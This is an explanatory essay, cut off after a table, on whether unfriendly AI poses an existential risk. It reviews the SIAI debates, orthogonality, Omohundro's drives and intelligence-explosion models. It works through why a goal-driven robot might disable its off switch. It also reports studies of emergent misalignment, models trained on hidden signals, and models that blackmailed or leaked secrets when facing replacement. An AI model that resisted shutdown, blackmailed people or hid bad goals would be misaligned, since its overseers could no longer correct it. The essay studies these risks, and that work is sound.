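# Whether unfriendly AI is a credible existential threat, and who works on it seriously

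## What is claimed when unfriendly AI is called an existential threat

Unfriendly AI is a highly capable artificial intelligence whose goals conflict with human survival or welfare, whether or not anyone intended the conflict. Around 2010, a small group of writers, researchers and donors argued that such an AI could cause human extinction and that almost nobody competent was trying to prevent it. Others read the same arguments and were unpersuaded, or were partly persuaded but unwilling to pay for the remedy. Much of the dispute concerned the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), an American non-profit that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to found in 2000. It took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013.

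### The machine people had in mind

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was not an AGI because it could only play chess. A superintelligence is an intelligence far better than the best humans in nearly every field, including machine design.

SIAI traced its worry about the step from AGI to superintelligence to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, the ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any person could, and that machine could design one better still. The result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion",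 in which AI improves AI and each round makes the next one easier or faster.

Good's paper opens with a call to build advanced AI, not a warning about it: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later quotations often drop that condition, even though the worry about unfriendly AI is that it might not be met.

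Good's reasoning doesn't establish how fast an intelligence explosion would be. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) conceded in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a short statement of SIAI's case, that the easy improvements might come first and the rest might get harder and harder, though they expected the pace to be high. A hard takeoff is an intelligence explosion too fast for people to react to or correct.

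Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's name for an AI whose designers have made sure that its goals are good for people and stay that way as it grows more capable. Yudkowsky and colleagues write that an AI might make a million changes to its own code, and that none of these changes can be allowed to have a catastrophic effect.

An AI can be unfriendly without hating people. People need energy and raw materials to stay alive, and a superintelligent machine might have other uses for both. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as it can. It would use people's atoms for this without any hostility towards them. An AI can also be neither Friendly nor unfriendly. Yudkowsky's later glossary entry *Friendly AI* gives the example of a genie-like system that considers only short-term objectives, and also puts a rock in this category.

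Deliberate misuse of AI is a separate danger. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, an overview by the charity evaluator GiveWell, lists both the use of AI as a weapon or a tool of social control and a powerful AI whose values do not match humanity's. A tyrant with a perfectly obedient AI could do enormous harm, and the fault would lie with the tyrant's goals.

### What makes a risk existential

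The word "existential" has a technical meaning in this debate, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied it. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by scope, meaning how many people a disaster would strike, and by intensity, meaning how badly it would hurt each of them. (A later version has "severity" for intensity.) Three levels of scope and two of intensity make six boxes, with one example in each:

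| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

An endurable disaster may cause great destruction, but its victims can recover or find ways to live with the damage. A terminal disaster kills its victims or permanently cripples them so badly that they can no longer lead anything like the life they hoped for. Bostrom counts severe brain injury and a lifetime in prison as terminal for an individual. At the global level, even a world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade counts as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan might be terminal for the cities it hit, but it would not be existential.

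An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Unfriendly AI could cause either. In a 2006 lecture, available as IEET's *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007), Bostrom listed "badly programmed superintelligence" as a cause of sudden extinction and "flawed superintelligence" as a cause of futures in which an advanced civilisation arises but is limited and disappointing. Most of the dispute over SIAI concerned extinction.

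The lecture also considered ageing, which kills everybody and so looks both global and terminal on the simple grid, though few people would call it a threat to humanity's future. Bostrom therefore added a wider level of scope for harms that carry over to later generations. Failing to cure ageing today is not such a harm, because later generations can still try. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) used "crushing" in place of "terminal" and required an existential risk to be "pan-generational", meaning that it affects all or almost all future generations.

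*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticises the grid for setting the bar needlessly high, so that planet-wide mass suffering falls into a lesser category as long as humanity survives it. Bostrom had said in 2002 that "endurable" did not mean acceptable or minor, but the criticism still has some force when people use the grid to decide where money should go.

For the argument about AI, it matters more that the grid's six boxes leave out probability, which Bostrom treated as a third dimension. When people call something an existential risk, they are saying how bad it would be and almost nothing about how likely it is. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. It is now clear that this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk because it had some probability given what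 was known at the time, and people have to act on the knowledge they have.

Bostrom's catalogue, which set a low bar for inclusion, lists a superintelligence that people have programmed badly. In his example, they ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Bostrom tried to rank the sudden extinction scenarios roughly by probability, and he put this one fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that the world is a computer simulation that gets shut down. He offered the ranking only as a basis for discussion.

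### From the mailing lists to Less Wrong

The people who first took up the argument met on mailing lists in the late 1990s. Yudkowsky posted to the Extropians list, launched his own list, Singularitarian, in March 1999, and from February 2000 wrote for SL4, where transhumanists (people who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits) discussed superintelligence and existential risk. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates SIAI's founding by Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins to 27 July 2000. According to MIRI, the original goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and Yudkowsky realised only over the next three years that getting such a machine to share humane values would be a problem. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) opened at Oxford in 2005 and closed in 2024. Less Wrong, a community blog that grew out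 of Yudkowsky's essays on human reasoning, started in 2009.

In the summer of 2010, a Less Wrong member with the username XiXiDu posted *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* XiXiDu could follow much of the reasoning but could not tell whether it had any basis. XiXiDu asked what data lay behind the probability estimates, why nobody outside the group had reviewed the arguments, and why, if the danger was so great, people such as the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the economist Robin Hanson were not visibly alarmed. XiXiDu called the whole structure a castle in the air. The post drew more than 600 comments, and in one of them XiXiDu mentioned being an SIAI donor.

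In a long reply, Yudkowsky referred XiXiDu to his earlier debate with Hanson about hard takeoff and asked other readers to find the links. He also argued that uncertainty did not justify suspending judgement: a donor should account for all doubts in a probability, then give to whichever cause is expected to do the most good per additional dollar. This is fairly standard advice on spending money under uncertainty, but the donor still needs a probability to start with, which is what XiXiDu had asked for.

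### Three claims that need different evidence

A good deal of the confusion in that thread comes from treating "what the SIAI claims" as one thing. It is at least three:

- The possibility claim is that unfriendly AI could cause human extinction.
- The default claim is that advanced AI built without a special safety design will probably cause human extinction.
- The priority claim is that work on this risk is the best use of the next dollar or the next researcher.

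The possibility claim needs only a coherent story that nobody can rule out, so it is easy to defend but not very informative. The economist Bryan Caplan, answering Yudkowsky on Econlib, remarked that, taken literally, there is a "possibility" of Yudkowsky's scenarios in every scenario, and wished that he had given a probability and a time frame. Anyone who makes the default claim is committed to a probability, and so to a view about how AI systems will acquire their goals and how fast they will improve. The priority claim also depends on whether anything can be done, who is already doing it, and what the same money would achieve elsewhere.

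Suppose a donor in 2010 thinks there is a one in a hundred chance that advanced AI, built with ordinary engineering care, kills everyone. She accepts the possibility claim, because one in a hundred is well above zero. She rejects the default claim, which requires the chance to be better than even. She gives her $1,000 to a malaria charity because she sees no sign that anyone yet knows what research would reduce the risk. She may be wrong on any of these points, but more stories about an AI that turns everything into paperclips would not change her mind. Showing her a research programme that works would be a better way to win her donation than disputing her estimate.

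GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky took a position much like hers. On GiveWell's blog (2010), he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion, but that he did not consider SIAI a strong opportunity for donors. When it interviewed SIAI the following February, GiveWell (2011) agreed outright that unfriendly AI is an existential risk, but still asked whether it should tell SIAI's existing donors to stop giving.

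The priority claim can also hold without the default claim. In the 2006 lecture transcribed by IEET, Bostrom said that even a 1 or 2 per cent chance of existential disaster would deserve concern, given the stakes. The case for giving also doesn't depend on optimism about the recipient. One donor who answered *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* gave because no other group came close, despite thinking it very likely that SIAI would fail in its mission in every way.

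People judging unfriendly AI usually go wrong at this first step, by treating the three claims as one. A supporter shows that catastrophe is possible and then argues as if he had shown it to be likely, or a sceptic finds the default claim unproven and dismisses the whole subject. The vocabulary makes this mistake easy. LessWrong Wiki's *Unfriendly artificial intelligence* includes the default claim with its definition of the term, saying there are strong reasons to expect almost any powerful AGI to be lethal unless someone explicitly programs it to be benevolent.

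SIAI's official writing was more careful at the time. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that a broad range of designs "could cause human extinction" if they reached an intelligence explosion, and that it was not their job to predict whether things would go well or badly. But the institute, since renamed MIRI, now says that "the default outcome is human extinction" and that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development until researchers have worked out how to give such systems the right goals.

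### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel publicly separated the possibility claim from the default claim in October 2010. He still advised SIAI, where he had held the title of Director of Research, and he was building an AGI system called OpenCog, which SIAI had helped to fund in 2008. When he blogged about his AGI work that autumn, readers influenced by SIAI filled the comments with the charge that creating an AGI without a proof of its Friendliness amounted to killing everyone.

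Goertzel (2010) called that charge the "Scary Idea" in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The idea is that progress towards advanced AGI, without a design that is provably non-dangerous, is highly likely to bring about an involuntary end to the human race. This is the default claim with an especially demanding standard of safety, and Goertzel noted that its proponents rarely explained what "provably" meant. He rejected the idea, but in the same post he agreed with Bostrom that AGI is a potential existential risk which in the worst case could wipe out humanity, and added that nanotechnology, biotechnology and narrower kinds of AI could do so too.

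He also rejected the priority claim. He worried more about people misusing early AGI systems than about hard takeoffs, and he thought it would be an extremely bad idea to hold back from building AGI on speculative grounds, given the diseases it might cure.

Both camps accepted the possibility claim. In January 2012, Luke Muehlhauser, by then SIAI's executive director, opened a written debate with Goertzel by setting out where they seemed to agree. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) starts from the propositions that AGI is likely this century, that it will transform the world, and that it is a potential existential risk that will take careful effort to manage.

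Goertzel had trouble finding the argument he wanted to criticise. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject, he said, and had not seen a clear logical case for the Scary Idea laid out anywhere; he asked readers to send him a link if one existed. In the meantime he put the case together himself, from things he had often heard and read from people around SIAI. His reconstruction has four premises:

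1. A mind picked at random from the space of all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human value is fragile as well as complex, so an AGI with only roughly human values is likely to diverge rapidly into something with little or no respect for them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level of intelligence a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
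4. A hard takeoff that starts from anything other than a provably Friendly design is highly likely to end in a system that does not respect humans' right to exist.

Because an opponent wrote the list, supporters could reject parts of it, and some on Less Wrong objected to the wording about fragile values. They thought the main problem was that programmers would find even roughly human values very hard to build in, and would underestimate the difficulty. Still, the list gave both sides specific claims to argue about, which the long thread under XiXiDu's post had not.

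Goertzel allowed that the argument makes sense for anyone who accepts its premises. He found the premise about random minds reasonably plausible but agreed much less with the others. The premises about random minds and fragile values are mainly reasons to believe that a takeoff would end badly, while the premise about speed explains why nobody would get the chance to correct a mistake. A person can therefore doubt that a takeoff would be fast and still think the AI's goals would be dangerous, or the reverse.

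The strength of the conclusion also depends on how the probabilities combine. Suppose, for illustration, that a hard takeoff has a 60 per cent chance of happening and an 80 per cent chance of ending in extinction if it does. The chance of extinction by this route is then 48 per cent. That would be an appalling risk, but not a "highly likely" outcome. Anyone who holds the Scary Idea therefore needs either near certainty at both steps or a second route to extinction that does not involve a hard takeoff.

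## Would a capable AI have goals hostile to people?

An AI able to kill everyone would do so only if something in its workings led it to. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter that appeared in print in 2008, Yudkowsky (2006) called it the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy to infer what an AI will do from what it could do. An example is arguing that the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes because a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities. Yudkowsky aimed the criticism at both pessimists and optimists, since an AI's ability to destroy humanity or cure diseases doesn't show that it would have a motive to do either.

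### How different from people a mind could be

Yudkowsky thought people misjudge AI because every powerful intelligence their ancestors met was human, and humans are unusually alike. They are alike because a complex adaptation needs many genes that work together. If it needs ten, and only half the population carries each of them, about one person in 1,024 will have the complete set. Natural selection can therefore build complex adaptations only out of genes that nearly everybody has. That is why people in every known culture feel joy, anger, fear and disgust, and show them with the same facial expressions.

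AI designers work under no such constraint. Yudkowsky wrote that two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. Human minds are a tiny part of the range of possible minds, so asking "what would I do?" is a poor way to predict an AI's behaviour.

Intelligence alone is no reason to assume that an AI will be kind, jealous or ambitious, but it doesn't follow that the AI will be hostile. Yudkowsky warned against generalising about all possible minds. He saw the task as picking out one particular system whose good effects somebody could vouch for.

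People around SIAI sometimes drew a much stronger conclusion. In his dialogue with Muehlhauser, Goertzel recalled that SIAI's Anna Salamon had presented the Scary Idea to a university class in 2010. He said that when he asked why she believed it, she answered that the odds of a random mind being friendly were effectively zero.

A share of the space of possible minds is a probability only if we specify how a mind is selected. Yampolskiy (2014) treats the space of minds as the space of computer programs that exhibit intelligence. There are infinitely many possible programs, and no probability distribution can give every item on an infinite list the same chance. "A random mind" therefore has no definite meaning, and in practice engineers choose what to build. Goertzel argued less formally that nobody is proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to give an AGI a friendly-looking goal system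 and a roughly human-like architecture, raise it with care, and bring it into society. Muehlhauser conceded that the Scary Idea was a common view at SIAI and that nobody had yet published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him.

Goertzel's objection succeeds, but only against the version of the argument about random minds. Good intentions narrow the range of minds engineers might build only if their methods work. Yudkowsky had already described how those methods might fail. Researchers pile up algorithms that do useful things, never understand how the combination works, and believe on thin evidence that it will be friendly. That is a fair description of how companies now make language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers train a network on a vast amount of text, train it further on examples of good behaviour, and test the result, rather than writing its goals in by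 hand. Experiments can investigate how often this produces the goals they intended, and the number of possible minds has little bearing on the answer.

### Intelligence without good intentions

Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that we should not rely on a very intelligent machine to see that making paperclips is a silly thing to live for. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal, one that an agent pursues for its own sake. One of his examples is a superintelligence that cares only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

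The answer depends heavily on what "intelligence" means. Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and it is hard to see why skill at reaching goals would determine which goals to have. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this man irrational. Bostrom left that open, because the man could still be an excellent planner. He argued similarly that even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, an AI might be unable to understand them and still plan better than anyone.

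There are exceptions in extreme cases. A very simple system can't hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. *Arguing orthogonality, published form* defends the narrower claim that agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, and that if people can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals. Sceptics of the wider argument tend to accept something like this. Caplan (2016) found much of Yudkowsky's vocabulary too full of jargon to judge, but agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

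But the thesis is about what is possible. Bostrom wrote in a footnote that it doesn't show how easy it would be to give a superintelligence any particular goal, so it can't establish the default claim on its own. He added that a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, would probably be technically easier to build in than human values. That was a reasonable guess in 2012, but it looks weaker now that the most capable systems begin by learning to imitate human writing. Bostrom did allow that a digital mind might inherit its motives, but he was thinking of a detailed copy of a human brain. It is much less clear what a language model inherits from the human writing it learns from.

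Goertzel hoped that empathy might grow with intelligence. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, he suggested that enough real-world intelligence might bring a sense of connectedness with the universe, which would stop an AI from crushing other minds. He admitted he was no more sure of this than of the opposite. In the later dialogue, he called the goal of rearranging every molecule into an image of Mickey Mouse "stupid", and Muehlhauser replied that it was stupid only by the standards of someone with different goals.

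Goertzel then made a better version of the argument, that a highly intelligent system is very unlikely to end up with the Mickey Mouse goal if it interacts freely with the world and can revise its top-level goals as it learns. This is a prediction about which goals learning systems actually reach, so orthogonality doesn't contradict it. Goertzel acknowledged that he had no rigorous argument for the prediction. Yudkowsky illustrated a reason to doubt it with a pill that would make him enjoy murder. He would refuse the pill because he currently prefers that people not die. An AI indifferent to people would have the same kind of reason to refuse a change that made it fond of them.

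### The coffee robot and its off switch

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued that even an AI with a harmless goal could do harm. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) identified several "drives", tendencies that an advanced AI will have unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. The argument starts from the need for consistent preferences. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 presentation, Omohundro described an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive in circles, burning fuel without ever becoming better off by its own standards.

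According to a theorem from economics, an agent that nobody can exploit through such inconsistencies behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. An expected-utility maximiser gives each outcome a number, weights it by the outcome's probability, and chooses the action with the highest total. Omohundro expected self-improving AIs to remove their own inconsistencies and come close to this ideal. Such an agent would have reason to protect its utility function, because a future self with different goals would stop serving the present ones. It would also try to stay switched on and to acquire space, energy and matter, since these are useful for nearly any goal.

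Bostrom restated this as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate goals help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He disliked the word "drive", pointing out that almost everyone has good reasons to file a tax return but nobody would call that a drive.

The case of the off switch is simple enough to calculate. Scientific American has used the example of a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. Suppose its utility is 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't, so that its expected utility is just the probability of coffee. Four numbers matter:

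- *p* is the probability that the coffee arrives if the robot keeps running.
- *q* is the probability that the coffee arrives if somebody switches the robot off.
- *s* is the probability that somebody will try to switch it off.
- *c* is the cost of disabling the switch, for instance the chance that the delay ruins the errand.

If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is (1 − *s*)*p* + *sq*. If it disables the switch, its expected utility is *p* − *c*. Disabling is the better option when *p* − *c* is the larger, which simplifies to

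*s*(*p* − *q*) > *c*.

Let *p* be 0.9, *s* 0.05 and *c* 0.01. The result then depends on what the robot expects after a shutdown:

| After a shutdown | *q* | *s*(*p* − *q*) | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody fetches the coffee | 0 | 0.045 | Disable the switch |
| A colleague will probably fetch it | 0.8 | 0.005 | Leave it alone |
| A colleague is more reliable than the robot | 0.95 | −0.0025 | Leave it alone |
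| The designers score any shutdown as 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | Leave it alone |

The robot would have reason to disable its switch, even without any fear of death, if its utility function counts what happens after the shutdown and the shutdown makes coffee less likely. Bostrom stated a similar condition, that the agent's goal must extend some way into the future and the agent must be able to help achieve it by still being there. If an identical robot stood ready to take over, *q* would equal *p* and the first robot would have no reason to resist. Bostrom noted that software that can copy itself may give little weight to the survival of any one copy, though it would still have reason to protect its goal.

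The last row is an example of explicitly counteracting the drive. It removes the robot's reason to resist but gives it no reason to keep its switch in working order. It also assumes the designers can write the utility function they want.

An AI with an open-ended goal has a much stronger reason to resist shutdown. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes a chess robot whose utility rises with every game it wins against good players. If it expects to win 10,000 games a year for twenty years, a 1 per cent chance of permanent shutdown reduces its expected wins by 2,000. It would give up nearly that many wins to disable its off switch. A modest goal is safer, though perhaps not as safe as it looks. Bostrom imagined an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep gathering resources to recheck the count, as long as further checking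 didn't require giving up anything it valued.

None of these calculations includes violence. A coffee robot that attacked its owner would almost certainly fail to deliver the coffee, so its *c* would be very large. The argument implies a threat to human life only if an AI is so capable that people can do little to raise *c*, which is one reason supporters cared so much about a hard takeoff.

### Do real systems maximise anything?

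Omohundro's reasoning is easy to follow. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he reported that his nine-year-old nephew could explain it to friends, but also that members of his lecture audiences had stood up and shouted that it was wrong. The conclusion is still a prediction about machines that did not exist when he made it, and *AI prediction case study 5* classes it as resting on philosophical argument and expert judgement.

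A chess program is an awkward example for Omohundro's argument. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the positions and moves it searches. More computing power will make it search further, but no legal chess move protects the power supply. This is correct about Deep Blue, but Omohundro's robot acts in the physical world and has a model of that world that includes itself. So his argument doesn't apply to every program with a goal, and it applies more to a system that can carry out tasks on a company's computers than to one that only plays chess.

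Goertzel objected that the drives would appear only where distinct AIs compete for resources. Competition plays a part in Omohundro's account, because rivals exploit inconsistent agents, but the coffee robot has no rivals and the inequality still holds. Goertzel's other objection is harder to answer. Working everything out from an explicit goal takes so much computation that he doubted a real intelligent system could run entirely that way. Much of its behaviour would come from processes that no stated goal controls, and its goals might drift.

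Bostrom's paper gives this some support. The economic theorem shows that an inconsistent agent *can* lose out to someone clever enough to exploit it. An agent that never meets such a person, or refuses all bets, has little to gain from becoming perfectly consistent, and doing so takes effort. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that advanced AIs will turn into maximisers. Still, a system that plans towards results in the world, even roughly, will sometimes find that a shutdown would interfere with its plans. Whether it then resists depends on what else it learned in training.

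### Would roughly human values be good enough?

Goertzel also rejected the premise that human value is fragile. He considered human values fairly robust because they have changed over the centuries, already take many forms and will keep changing alongside technology.

Goertzel's reply concerns values shifting gradually among people, none of whom can impose theirs on everybody else, whereas the premise that value is fragile concerns a powerful maximiser that lacks one of our values. Suppose an AI runs a city, and its designers told it to value health, safety and wealth but forgot privacy. It would give up any amount of privacy for the slightest gain in safety, because privacy adds nothing to its total. A human mayor who also ignored privacy would have to face voters, courts and journalists. Leaving out one value in four could ruin the result, even though the AI shares the other three with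 us.

Goertzel's version of the premise, in which an AI's goals rapidly diverge from its original ones, made the premise easier to reject. It is also hard to reconcile with Omohundro's argument that AIs will protect the goals they have. The premise is stronger if the AI keeps exactly the goals it started with, including any mistakes in them.

How much this matters depends on whether the AI maximises an objective and how it acquires its values. A hand-written list of values will have gaps. Goertzel thought that people hold their values mostly as know-how and empathy, which nobody can write down precisely, and that an AGI would learn them best by interacting with people. Language models do learn from examples, though these are mostly text.

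### What narrow training did to language models

Surprising evidence on this comes from fine-tuning, which means giving an existing model extra training on a small set of examples. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. In conversations unrelated to programming, it also began to praise Nazi ideology, give people dangerous advice and say that AIs should enslave humans.

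When the model was asked eight selected questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, another AI model judged 20 per cent of its answers to be misaligned (harmful or contrary to human interests). The rate for the original GPT-4o was zero. When the experiment used the newer GPT-4.1 instead, the rate was about 50 per cent. The rate depends heavily on the choice of questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that the original experiments found only 6 per cent on a broader set of 48 questions.

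Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment. In their control experiments, models trained on secure code didn't show it, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, say for a lesson on security. Only the apparent purpose of the insecure code had changed, so the model seems to have learned what kind of assistant would insert a flaw into someone's program without telling them.

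That is also some of the better evidence that models learn what humans value from text, since a model that couldn't tell sabotage from teaching could hardly react so strongly to the difference. But a model can know what people value without being guided by it, and the human writing it learns from also includes many villains. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that are associated with a harmful persona and exist before any fine-tuning. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to a model that hadn't been through the harmful fine-tuning raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent.

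These results don't fit well with Yudkowsky's picture of a mind very unlike a human one. The misaligned models resemble nasty people, and they probably learned the nastiness from their training text. The results also give little support to Omohundro's argument, because Betley and colleagues describe the harmful behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal. As far as anyone can tell, a chatbot that recommends violence in one answer out of five isn't carrying out a plan, as a superintelligence that killed people for their atoms would be. Betley and colleagues also caution that their tests may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice.

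The experiments do count against the claim that careful engineers will give an AI the goals they intend. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model write sequences of numbers and removed any that contained numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The remaining sequences would have looked harmless to an engineer checking them, but training another model on them could still make it misaligned.

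It is less clear that the problem gets worse as models improve. Betley and colleagues found the effect strongest in the most capable models they tested. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight openly available models on thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They scored the rise in bad behaviour as a share of the largest rise possible, so a model that went from 20 to 60 per cent would score 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. The scores had no clear relation to model size, and the two newest models scored lowest.

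This is encouraging, but it is limited evidence of a trend. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, and they suspect that Qwen3.8-27B scored so low because their fine-tuning method doesn't reach much of its unusual architecture. The other new model, Gemma-4-31B, averaged only 0.079 but scored 0.425 on deception.

In 2025, Lynch and colleagues tested the shutdown argument more closely by simulating fictional companies in which models handled email and had only harmless business goals. Some of the models resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when they faced replacement or when the company's plans conflicted with their goals, behaviour they called agentic misalignment. This is much closer to what Omohundro predicted than an outburst about enslaving humanity is. However, the scenarios left the models few harmless alternatives, and models trained on many thrillers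 might simply have continued the story. Either explanation would be a problem for a company that gave such a model real authority, but only Omohundro's, that the behaviour comes from pursuing goals as such, would give reason to expect it from more capable systems.

Developers have remedies for emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models master the narrow task before they become misaligned, which suggests that stopping training earlier could help. Betley and colleagues, who also tracked models during training, doubted that this would be enough. Developers can also mix harmless examples into the training data, or train the model on harmless examples afterwards. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested these remedies and found that a treated model can give good answers to simple questions, such as how to make money quickly, but still misbehave when something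 in the context triggers the behavior.

Bostrom had warned that an AI might cooperate with people while this served its goal and turn on them once circumstances changed. The treated models weren't doing this, and nothing suggests that they had a plan to hide. But they would look the same as a really safe model on an ordinary test, so good answers to ordinary questions are weak evidence of what a far more capable system would do in an untested situation.

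## Could AI improve itself too fast to be corrected?

The misaligned models in these experiments did no harm, because the researchers were looking for problems and could delete the models. A bad goal matters much more if people don't have time to find and fix it. For example, engineers might need six months to notice that an AI has acquired a bad goal, work out why, and retrain it. If a new generation of AI arrives every two years, they will normally finish before the next one inherits the problem, but if each generation builds its successor in a week, about 26 more generations will exist by the time they finish. The AI they are trying to correct may by then be much better at hiding things than they are.

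That is why Goertzel's list of premises for the Scary Idea includes a hard takeoff. Without one, unfriendly AI looks more like other dangerous technologies, where people have small accidents first and learn from them.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's idea of an intelligence explosion into an explicit argument. It uses three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. There are three premises:

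1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

If all three premises are true, superintelligence will arrive before too long. Chalmers qualified every step with "absent defeaters". He supported the first premise partly by arguing that the brain is a machine, and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He drew on continuing advances in computer technology to support the second, and on Good's reasoning to support the third.

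Good's reasoning shows that each machine could design a better one, but not how much better. Suppose the first machine improves on its designer by 10 per cent, the next adds 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on. The improvements never stop, but no machine gets more than about 21 per cent better than the original designer. The process would reach superintelligence only if gains in intelligence kept bringing roughly proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent machines. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), a paper from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, calls the growth assumptions behind the argument scientifically implausible.

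Chalmers distinguished this from a second idea, the speed explosion. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AIs running on them take over the design work. The first doubling takes two years. The next takes one, because the designers now think twice as fast, and the one after that takes six months. As the doublings continue, the total time approaches four years. Physical limits would stop this at some point, but Chalmers thought they were probably far above human level.

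His argument supports an intelligence explosion but not, as it stands, a hard takeoff, because it allows for long timescales. He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, though he thought "within years" would also be reasonable. Someone can therefore accept the whole argument and still expect thirty years between AI+ and superintelligence, which would leave plenty of time for corrections.

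Chalmers gave human-level AI a better than even chance of arriving before 2100 but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He considered software a bigger obstacle than hardware. Good had earlier predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Yudkowsky, extrapolating from hardware in 1996, had predicted a singularity by 2021, an estimate he later dropped.

Defeaters are whatever keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Nuclear war could do this, as could people or machines losing interest, or someone actively preventing the research. Chalmers didn't define defeaters as everything that might stop superintelligence, because that would have made his conclusion nearly trivial. He admitted that the boundary is unclear for resource shortages, which might count as defeaters or might show that the systems never had the ability.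 One such shortage, of computing power for experiments, has become one of the main points in dispute.

### A simple model of the feedback

We can see what is at issue with a small model. Let *I* stand for the intelligence of the best AI, and assume that AI does all the research on improving AI. The speed of improvement is then

*dI*/*dt* = *c* · *I*^*k*

The constant *c* sets the initial pace. The exponent *k* measures the returns on intelligence put back into research, that is, how much faster a smarter AI improves itself. Let *I* be 1 at the start and *c* be 0.1 a year. The solutions for three values of *k* are (1 + *ct*/2)² for 0.5, *e*^(*ct*) for 1, and 1/(1 − *ct*/2)² for 1.5, which give these levels of intelligence:

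| Year | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

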